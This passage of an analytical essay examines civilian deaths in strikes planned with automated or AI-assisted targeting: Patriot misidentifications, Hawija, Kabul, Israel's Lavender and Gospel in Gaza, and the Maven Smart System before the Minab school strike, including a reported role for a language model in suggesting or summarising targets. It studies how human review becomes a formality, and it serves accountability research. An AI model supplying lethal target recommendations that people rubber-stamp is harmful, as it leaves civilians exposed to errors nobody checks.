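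The same batteries engaged all nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, so switching off the automation might have led to more deaths than it prevented. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarised this as a finding that the systems had too much autonomy. Too much autonomy is only part of the problem, because a veto adds little if operators have learned to trust the software. The board's public summary blames no individual.

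### Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State (ISIS) built car bombs. The planners had calculated that no civilians would die. Explosives stored in the factory blew up and destroyed buildings far beyond it, killing at least 70 civilians. A member of the Dutch lower house put the number at 85 in a 2026 debate. The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force had carried out the attack.

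An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 and published an addendum a year later. The commission concluded that the intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). The summary given to the pilots did mention that homemade explosives had been detected there, but it left out the residential areas nearby.

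The Dutch relied on intelligence from their American partners. They had no intelligence officer at the air campaign's command centre in Qatar to judge the quality of that information and no lawyer there to test each attack against the law, although the United States had told the Netherlands what staff it should send. The commission said the Netherlands took this risk knowingly. It said the American commander also knowingly took a risk when he went ahead despite limited intelligence and a nearby neighbourhood, because he gave great weight to stopping the car bombs. In its view, both forces should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial area, including families who had fled there.

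Dutch officers took one precaution, moving the attack from nine in the evening to around midnight, and the commission thought they had acted with care. But the delay would protect only people who worked in the area and went home at night, not those who slept there.

An inquiry depends heavily on the records it receives. A Dutch pilot filmed the damage the morning after the attack. The commission repeatedly asked for the footage, and in 2022 the defence ministry replied that staff had judged it irrelevant and recorded over it. In March 2025, two months after the report came out, the minister telephoned Sorgdrager to say that the footage had been found at an air base. It showed destruction in residential districts as well as at the target. A searchable copy had been in a defence archive since November 2024, while the commission was still working.

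The commander of the Dutch detachment told the commission that he thought civilians might have died as soon as he saw the pilots' video of the explosion. Dutch forces must report such suspicions to prosecutors. An internal inquiry examined whether his report had been careful, complete and truthful, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence said it would not publish the outcome because it concerned an individual.

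### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family courtyard in Kabul. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports had warned of another attack involving a white Corolla.

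Drone crews followed Ahmadi for about eight hours as he ran errands and drove colleagues around the city. They took his stop near a suspected ISIS location as a sign that he belonged to the group, and when men loaded containers of water into the car, the crews mistook the containers for explosives. The analysts interpreted each ambiguous observation in light of earlier ones, so they grew more confident without much new evidence. Software is not known to have contributed to the misidentification.

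The Pentagon at first said it had stopped an imminent attack, and admitted the mistake in September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child would have been easy to miss in real time. His recommendations included giving someone on the strike team the job of challenging its conclusions. In December 2021 the secretary of defence, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice that nobody should be punished.

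### Trust, distrust and unasked questions

| Attack | What people relied on | What might have corrected them | Known consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Spoken reports of a descent | Altitude on the crew's own screens | One censure, later withdrawn |
| Belgrade | An estimated location and old databases | An analyst's doubts | One dismissal, six reprimands |
| Patriot | Automatic classification | Working identification signals, links to other radars | None in the public summary |
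| Hawija | A partner's intelligence and a damage estimate | Dutch specialists at the command centre | An inquiry with a secret outcome |
| Kabul | Analysts' reading of drone video | A child visible on the video | None |

Only the Patriot crews clearly went wrong by trusting a machine's classification. The Vincennes crew trusted a piece of equipment other than Aegis too much at the start, then listened to a colleague instead of Aegis. This is usually cited as an example of distrusting a machine, but nobody aboard considered the altitude and decided that Aegis was wrong. Showing the altitude on the captain's display, a change that Fogarty and Crowe both wanted considered, would help such a crew more than telling it to have more faith in its instruments.

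The main failure in both Belgrade and Hawija was that nobody asked an obvious question. In Belgrade it was how the officer had found the building, and in Hawija it was what a bomb would set off inside a bomb factory. Kabul fits this pattern less clearly, because the analysts spent hours trying to work out what Ahmadi was doing, though they apparently gave too little thought to whether he was the wrong man.

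More time would probably have helped on the Vincennes, where Rogers had less than five minutes. It would have done little for the analysts in the Kabul case, who had most of a day, or for the reviewers in the Belgrade case, who had no reason to suspect the coordinates. In most of these cases, the people who could have stopped the attack received someone else's conclusion without the evidence behind it. An officer who receives a score of 87 from a machine is in the same position, though people passed on most of the earlier conclusions.

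These cases are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail, and they don't show whether people or machines are more reliable. Inquiries follow disasters, and nobody investigates an attack that a doubtful officer called off or that good software prevented. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Dutch F-16s used weapons more than 2,100 times in the campaign against ISIS, and the commission examined one night of it.

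Punishment was rare, with the CIA's dismissal of one officer the clearest exception. There are good reasons for leniency. Most of the people involved made honest mistakes, some under fire, and witnesses who fear for their careers tell investigators less. Punishing the last person in the chain would also have missed the database managers, trainers and planners who made the mistake likely. But the inquiries seldom held those people to account either. The Patriot's faulty identification system had repeatedly failed in exercises before the war, and the board's public summary does not name anyone who should have fixed it.

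## Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The investigators of the Vincennes had data tapes and could question the crew. The public has mostly accounts from unnamed intelligence officers and the army's description of its own rules to go on in judging the targeting software that Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. These two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest, but whether Israel's use of the software was lawful depends on a few facts on which they differ.

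### The three systems

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and open sources. According to journalists and the army, software then processes this material and produces targets much faster than analysts could. Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that if many intelligence reports about a militant mention the same address, the software might propose that address, which will often be his family's home.

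Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call, that the Lavender software rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned from data on known members and looks for the same characteristics among 2.3 million people. In a 2021 book, the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 described a similar machine and gave examples of such characteristics, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address.

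"Where's Daddy?" tracks people who are already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. It affects who else is in the building during a strike, but it does not choose the targets.

### What the officers said

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked with the software. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed a man's home to kill him only if he was a senior commander, and only after an officer had checked his role, found his address and established that he was in. After 7 October it allowed such strikes on every member of the military wings, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, and analysts could not have researched tens of thousands of them one by one, so the army turned to Lavender.

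Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the score threshold. The figure counts people marked as suspected militants, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. B. said that his superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when no one scored high enough, the staff attacked at a lower threshold. At times the software then proposed police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

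About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without further research into each man. Staff had first checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. Because they checked only people the software had marked, this figure measures its precision. The size of the sample matters less than what the checkers compared the entries with and what they counted as a link. In a sample of 300, chance could shift the result by about three percentage points either way. Abraham describes the 90 per cent in one place as affiliated with Hamas and in another as members of its military wing, a much narrower group. One source said the training data included civil defence workers. The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time.

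B. said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, for instance by listening to the voice, because the military wings have no women. He thought he had "zero added value as a human". The check could not catch what he called the most common mistake, a fighter giving his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The check was a single fixed test, so the developers could have automated it and removed the reviewer without changing the list.

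The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. One said the army allowed up to 20 for each junior fighter in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a few senior commanders. Three officers said the army attacked junior fighters only with unguided bombs, to save the expensive ones.

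Another officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army attacks 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and 10 of the 100 marked men are not fighters. The attacks kill 1,010 civilians. Flawless identification would have spared the ten men and the 100 people living with them, about one in nine of the civilians killed. The other 900 civilian deaths result from the decision to bomb junior fighters at home and from how many such deaths the army allowed. On these assumptions, the limits on civilian deaths mattered far more than Lavender's error rate, which is the subject of much of the debate.

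Some of the officers defended the practice, which makes their description more credible, because people who approve of a procedure have little reason to invent its worst features. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That worry about human reviewers is reasonable, but by the officers' own account, the army could not have listed most of these men without Lavender, so grieving soldiers would not have selected the same targets in its place.

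### The army's account

The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, replied in a statement that it has since updated. It says it is completely false that the two tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them for unlawful attacks. According to the IDF, Gospel, first used in an operation in 2021, suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection, and an analyst then independently examines the basis for each suggestion. The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and links existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, that it is not a list of people the army may attack, and that an entry in it is not enough to identify someone as a target.

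The army places both tools at the start of a longer process. A standing order of its Intelligence Directorate, binding on every intelligence officer, requires a trained analyst to identify each target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after considering legal and humanitarian advice and the military situation. Staff must weigh the expected advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike individually rather than by category. The army argues that the tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts better access to current intelligence.

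Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the process on similar grounds. Elliott reports that they describe the use of such tools as a very preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers study the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a proposal and send it back. If so, they were exercising a real power to refuse, though it would help to know how often they rejected proposals to target junior men, and why.

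The army mainly describes what its rules require and gives no figures for the time spent on each target, the share of suggestions that analysts reject, or the errors found afterwards. One of its denials is also hard to reconcile with an officer's public remarks. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the army said in April 2024 that it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives. Yet Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had helped identify Hamas missile commanders in May 2021, and that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He does not name Lavender in the quoted remarks, and he too insisted that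 people make the decisions.

### What both sides accept and what remains in dispute

| Question | Abraham's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that rates people and marks those above a threshold | A database that cross-references intelligence |
| Is an entry enough to make a junior fighter a target? | Yes, once someone had confirmed that he was male | No, an analyst must examine the intelligence and an officer must approve |
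| How does the army weigh civilian deaths? | By a fixed limit for each junior fighter in the first weeks | By a separate assessment of every strike |
| Who approves the attack? | A person, often as a formality | An operational commander |

Both sides accept that the army used software to sort intelligence about people and buildings on a large scale, and that a person approved targets before they were bombed. Elliott thinks most of the remaining differences can be reconciled, because the army describes how the process is supposed to work and the officers describe what happened in the first weeks. He notes that the army has not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews.

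This is plausible for much of the dispute, but it doesn't address the most serious allegation. The officers said that the army itself had tested the list and then authorised them to rely on it, not that tired soldiers had skipped a procedure. If that is true, the army's rules in those weeks differed from the ones it describes. Its statement refers to the regulations "in force", so it could be accurate for June 2024 without showing what the army permitted in October 2023.

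Elliott also argues that the pace of the bombing made careful review implausible. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at any time. His figures would give each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target, which is short for a house full of people but 50 times as long as 20 seconds. Staff may also have prepared some of the targets before the war. These strikes took place more than a week before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, so they are weak evidence of how the army used the lists.

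Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a published comment that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target and that Elliott had accepted anonymous sources too readily. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so few targets could have been too urgent to check properly.

Cox's point about sources deserves attention because some of the best-known details in Abraham's article have less support than he says he wants. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three people to confirm a claim. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, and two officers gave different limits for civilian deaths, although Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20. He also says in the podcast that checking the target's sex was the only check for many months, whereas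 the article placed this in the early stages of the war. His openly stated wish to expose war crimes is a reason to check his conclusions, but it does not explain why officers who saw nothing wrong with the practice described it in much the same way.

Outsiders have few ways to check claims about Lavender and Gospel. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes an editor at Local Call who says that any Israeli report involving the army must go through military censorship, so readers cannot know what the censor removed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems, though it suggests that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Server logs could settle more than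 another interview, because they might show how long each entry stayed open, which threshold applied that day, how many proposals the analysts rejected and which strikes began with a Lavender rating.

### Reporting from 2025

Journalists have since tried to trace particular deaths to the software. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) examined strikes including one on the family of a Mr Obeid, who believes the army killed them based on information from artificial intelligence. Survivors can establish who lived in a house and who died there, but they usually have no way to know whether an analyst, an informant or a program proposed the house as a target.

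In June 2025 +972 Magazine reported that the army was using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods empty before bombing them, and that hundreds of civilians had died within weeks. If the estimate leaves out a family, the commander cannot weigh their lives when judging whether the attack is proportionate, and may approve it even if he follows every later step properly.

The magazine reported in August 2025 that, according to a classified army database, Israel believed in May that it had killed about 8,900 militants. This implied that at least 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. The percentage covers the whole war, including the ground fighting, so it is not an error rate for Lavender. Even a list containing only fighters would produce the same percentage if each strike killed one fighter and five civilians near him.

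In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew cloud services from Unit 8200 after the magazine reported that the unit was storing millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. According to the podcast's host, lawyers or campaigners have used Abraham's investigations in efforts to hold Israel accountable in The Hague.

### Which precautions the law required

Lawyers have had to write about Lavender without knowing whether the reports are true. Michael Schmitt discussed Lavender and Gospel in June 2024 in Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's online publication. Wolf cites his analysis as one of many that stress the duty to verify. Most of these analyses focus on the reviewer, particularly her time, knowledge and biases. Wolf asks what the army could have done before an entry reached her. He uses the reported facts as an example without claiming they are true, and argues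 that the duty covers every stage at which someone could make an attack on a civilian less likely.

People first decide which group they may lawfully attack, then choose a method for recognising its members. In the reported case, they chose all members of the two military wings, and Wolf sees no sign that they used software in that decision. If they define the group too broadly, even accurate software will identify people they may not lawfully attack, and will do so faster. A slower method that relies on analysts may be obligatory if it makes fewer mistakes and the lives saved outweigh the military disadvantage. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to make more mistakes than analysts, so the army would have to compare the two.

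Being in a WhatsApp group does not make someone a target, but Wolf accepts that many weak signs can add up to strong evidence. In his invented example, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the armed group, and a person who shows nine has a chance of perhaps 80 per cent.

The first precaution is therefore to measure how many of the people marked by the software are civilians. By the officers' account the army did this, and it deserves some credit, but one measurement does not cover every later change of threshold. Wolf treats setting the threshold as a precaution itself, and he expects commanders to quantify both kinds of error before they set it. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the certainty required varies with the stakes. If so, a junior fighter at home with his family calls for a high threshold, because his death brings little advantage and a mistake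 may kill a whole household. B. said the threshold instead fell when the staff ran out of targets.

A reviewer can also apply a test that the software has not used, such as Wolf's example of checking a target's sex. The legal value of that check depends on how many wrong entries it removed, which can't have been many if most of the people wrongly marked were men.

Confirming who was using the phone would have directly addressed the most common error. If this check took ten minutes per target and caught half of the ten wrong entries in every hundred, it would take an analyst about 17 hours per hundred targets and save 55 lives, assuming ten other people in each house. Wolf allows an army to consider this burden, which here means fewer targets or more analysts. One of the officers argued that in war there is no time to research every junior fighter, but this argument is weak when the man would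 still be living at the same address the following week.

The army must also find the man it has listed. Wolf asks how often software like "Where's Daddy?" would report that someone had come home when he had not, a mistake that would undo any care taken over the list. Abraham reports that strikes sometimes destroyed a house while the marked man was elsewhere, because officers had not checked in real time. Wolf calls Emelie Andersin's article on Lavender the most detailed earlier study of precautions specific to such software. The article deals with facial recognition, where a match with the wrong face has the same result as a false report that someone is home. Attacking people at home also raises a legal problem under the separate duty to minimise civilian harm, since Wolf observes that this choice of place seems to maximise it.

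### How the verdict depends on the review

If analysts examined the intelligence behind each entry, a second officer approved their work and a commander weighed each strike, then Lavender helped the army search its files and did not replace anyone's judgment. Individual attacks could still be unlawful, but a critic would have to show what was wrong with each one. If B. is right, the army very probably breached the duty to verify for a large class of targets, because better checks were available and would have taken little effort relative to the lives at risk. Fixed limits on civilian deaths would also have replaced the individual assessment that the army says its procedures require. A voice check falls far short of the thorough verification that Israel's Supreme Court demanded in 2006.

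The truth may lie between these accounts, and may differ between October 2023 and later months. An analyst might have spent ten minutes on every file, but seen the rating first and found little in the file except the phone data that had produced it. Her review would formally comply with the army's procedure but add almost nothing to the software's conclusion. To judge such a case, an investigator would need to know whether the files held independent evidence, and what analysts did when it contradicted the rating. The IDF's description of Gospel would allow a review like hers, because it requires the analyst to examine the sources behind a suggestion but to consult others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant".

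## The Maven system and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Staff had planned the day's attacks with the Maven Smart System. American intelligence still listed the building as part of a military base, and that record was years out of date before anyone loaded it into the software. The argument about Lavender, by contrast, concerns how carefully officers reviewed entries that software had produced. People close to the events in Minab disagree about whether reliance on Maven contributed to the mistake.

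### What Maven takes in and recommends

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trained software on drone footage to recognise vehicles, people and other objects. Google, its first technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many kinds of data on a single display. It uses more than 150 data inputs, according to Bloomberg's investigation of the Minab strike, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). These inputs include radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

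Stanley said that staff also used Maven to find the unit best placed to strike a target and to generate plans of attack, including which munitions to use. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that the system can suggest possible targets. If Maven suggests the wrong unit, that unit's planners will probably notice, because they know what their unit can do, but the people inside a wrongly suggested building have no chance to object.

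Maven also draws on Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and writes that such models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Even a summary can mislead an officer if it leaves out the date of an old satellite image, because she will not know that she needs a newer one.

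Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. A former CIA director said he believed this was also true at Minab, where artificial intelligence had assisted with the targeting, the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reports. Neither man said what the person who approved the Minab target knew about it.

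American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. The count reached 13,000 within weeks, according to 72news.ru (2026), which cites The Atlantic. These figures show little about how long anyone spent on a target, because staff had listed many fixed sites long before the war. Officials told Bloomberg that staff used to take hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each one served the operation's objectives, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Staff could have used the time saved to check the intelligence, but the officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets.

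Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The software may have improved since then. These figures have little bearing on Minab, because the known failure there was in a database. Even perfect recognition software would have helped only if somebody had run it on a recent image of the site.

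### Early use in Somalia

Supporters of such software often argue that it will spare civilians. Shabibi's article, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, looks for evidence of that benefit in Somalia, where the United States had fought al-Shabaab and other insurgents with raids and drone strikes for over a decade. Maven's algorithms arrived at the Baledogle air base in December 2017, and their developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

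The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms assisted, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with others. They can only compare the periods before and after Maven was introduced. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

Other changes could explain the increase. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, before Maven arrived, and American forces began to strike more often. Civilian deaths could have risen for those reasons even if Maven made each strike safer. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so crews may have taken more risks there with or without the software. Observers may also have become better at recording deaths.

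The Somali evidence therefore weakly supports the claim that Maven harmed civilians. It is somewhat stronger evidence against the claim that such software reliably protects them, though the same changes could have hidden a benefit. Comparing deaths per strike for crews with and without Maven would give much better evidence, and the Pentagon presumably has the records to do this.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria, relying on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second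 review. As far as is known, the software was right that there was a vehicle. But the alert contained no information about who was in it, so someone still had to find that out, and the commander had to decide urgently.

### How a school stayed on file as a military site

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show the building's change of use. Builders fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). They also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to the following months. According to Bloomberg's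 analysis, the work was finished by 2017. By any of these dates, the school had been physically separate for about nine years or more when the missiles hit it.

The Post noted that the school might still have had ties to the Guard's navy. Those ties would not have made it a lawful target, because even a building that belongs to an organisation that fights has to contribute to military action before it can lawfully be attacked.

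At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. The Decoder's headline describes this as a note saying that the site was a school, but officials told Bloomberg only that the analyst had logged remarks about modifications. With a better connection between the tool and the database, a note that the site was a school should have taken the building off the target list at once, whereas a note about new walls and entrances would only have given a careful reader a reason to look again.

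The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on data entered by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees it and has been trying to replace it with an automated system, but the replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described long-standing defects in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry, so the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still marked it as a military target when the data went to Central Command. Much the same thing had happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

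NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already show the school's painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. Either the staff had older or poorer images than the report suggests, or the signs of a school were visible and nobody recognised them. Newer images would have solved the first problem, but the second would have required someone to check the images for signs of civilian use.

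### The checks before the attack

The school in Minab was probably a deliberate target, on a list that Central Command had maintained for years and that military lawyers could examine. Albergotti's military sources said that staff would have taken the building off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The separate no-strike list couldn't have protected the school unless someone had added it.

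Vetting might have found the mistake, but American doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder reports that, according to a former senior intelligence official, it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. If it didn't, it omitted a feasible step, since the target was not about to move. Even if it asked, the intelligence agencies may have checked an old entry against the same old records it was based on.

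Albergotti describes another review that normally takes place in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers see something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. That comparison would very likely have revealed the walls and the playground. But staff request it only if they are already suspicious, and a reviewer who had only the old information would have had little reason to be. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for the comparison.

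After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map the civilians around a target and propose less dangerous ways to attack it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of these teams, cutting their staff by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the teams in planning. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine. A review might still have missed the school, but anyone could have found it by searching the internet, and mapping where civilians live and work was the task most likely to reveal it.

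### The attack and the number of dead

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school building and its grounds on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Just Security instead describes a second and a third strike, and the Associated Press confirmed at least one missile. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks, experts thought fragments from the site looked like Tomahawk parts, and a video shows another Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval facility that day.

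Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, NPR reported that at least 165 civilians had died (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026), and Iranian state media later gave a total of 168. The highest figure, at least 175, comes from Iranian authorities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch also reviewed lists of dozens of names and matched some to those on body bags and coffins, so there is some evidence independent of the official totals. Whether staff should have found the school does not depend on which figure is right.

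### Human error and reliance on Maven

Within days of the strike, people suspected that artificial intelligence was to blame. In March, Albergotti reported that human analysts were at fault. Six months later, Bloomberg's investigation raised the question again with accounts from inside the Pentagon's inquiry.

| | Albergotti, March 2026 | Los Angeles Times (Bloomberg), September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
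| Who spoke | Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign | Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry |
| What went wrong | Analysts missed the changes or failed to enter them in the database | Outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts in civilian-harm staff and overreliance on Maven |
| Maven's part | Software would probably not have made this mistake | Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information |

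The two accounts agree that the database was wrong and that people had failed to correct it. Where they differ, Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they had taken part in the inquiry and had six more months of evidence. But they were anonymous, and the limits on what they could disclose make it hard to judge how much weight the inquiry gives to each cause.

According to Bloomberg, some Central Command staff apparently thought that Maven would warn them if the intelligence behind a target was stale. They may therefore have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current. That would be an error of omission, whereas most discussions of overreliance on targeting software concern officers who accept a wrong recommendation. Explicit training did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka's experiments, so telling staff to trust Maven less might not have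 been enough.

Officials could not explain why the staff expected such warnings. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing indicated its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. If that happened here, the staff relied on a check the company had never promised to provide, which is the kind of responsibility gap Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about. Palantir employs former senior officers, some of whom have high-level security clearances and work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They might have corrected the misunderstanding, but nobody has reported whether they knew about it.

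Albergotti's argument that artificial intelligence would probably have avoided the mistake is worth taking seriously, because Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and software can search listings and compare thousands of images without fatigue. Checking the site against an ordinary online map might have been enough to send it back to a person for review. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He has also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. A force short of experienced targeting staff has even more reason to want automatic checks.

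But this is an argument for software that Central Command evidently did not have, or did not use, in February. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir only later gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies, and the new function has already caught some anomalies. That supports Albergotti's view of what software can do. It also suggests that the staff who expected such warnings in February were wrong about the version they had. The new function also creates a risk, because officers will now have a better reason to trust a target when Maven raises no warning. The mistakes it has caught don't show how many it misses. Palantir or the Pentagon could measure that by planting known errors in test files.

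Several facts about Maven's part in the attack are still unknown. Officials said the Minab site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They did not say whether the software ranked it, staff picked it from a display, or it carried a score. The Guard's navy was already high on Central Command's list, so planners might have chosen the site without software. Nobody has reported whether Claude summarised the file, or whether the people who expected too much of Maven were the ones who handled this target. If Maven had not let staff prepare so many targets so quickly, they might have had time to look at a new picture, or they might have attacked the school a few days later on the same false record.

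Officials told The New York Times in March that the attack was "human error", regardless of how the target was selected (quoted in Futurism). They were right in the sense that people maintained the database, designed the checks and approved the attack, but this doesn't establish what those people believed the software had already done for them.

### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published a report on Iran's violent crackdown on the protests that began in December 2025 (UN Human Rights Council, 2026, A/HRC/63/61). The United Nations Human Rights Council, which set up the mission in 2022, had asked it to investigate the crackdown urgently. The report also covers two attacks of 28 February 2026, on the school in Minab and on a sports complex in Lamerd. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that both were war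 crimes committed by the United States. That standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would need, and the report is not legally binding.

The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report and used documents, satellite images, photographs and videos, according to Gulf News' *Report finds US attacks on Iranian school, sports complex*. In June it asked the American government for information and meetings but received no answer. It counted at least 178 civilians killed in the two attacks, 22 of them in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Reuters, however, describes the 22 as killed or injured. Central Command denies that it struck Lamerd.

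The UN mission found that the school building in Minab was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It also found that the building was clearly identifiable as civilian, with no evidence of military use, and that the United States had failed to update its intelligence and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission concluded that this went beyond negligence, because the United States had attacked while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the report.

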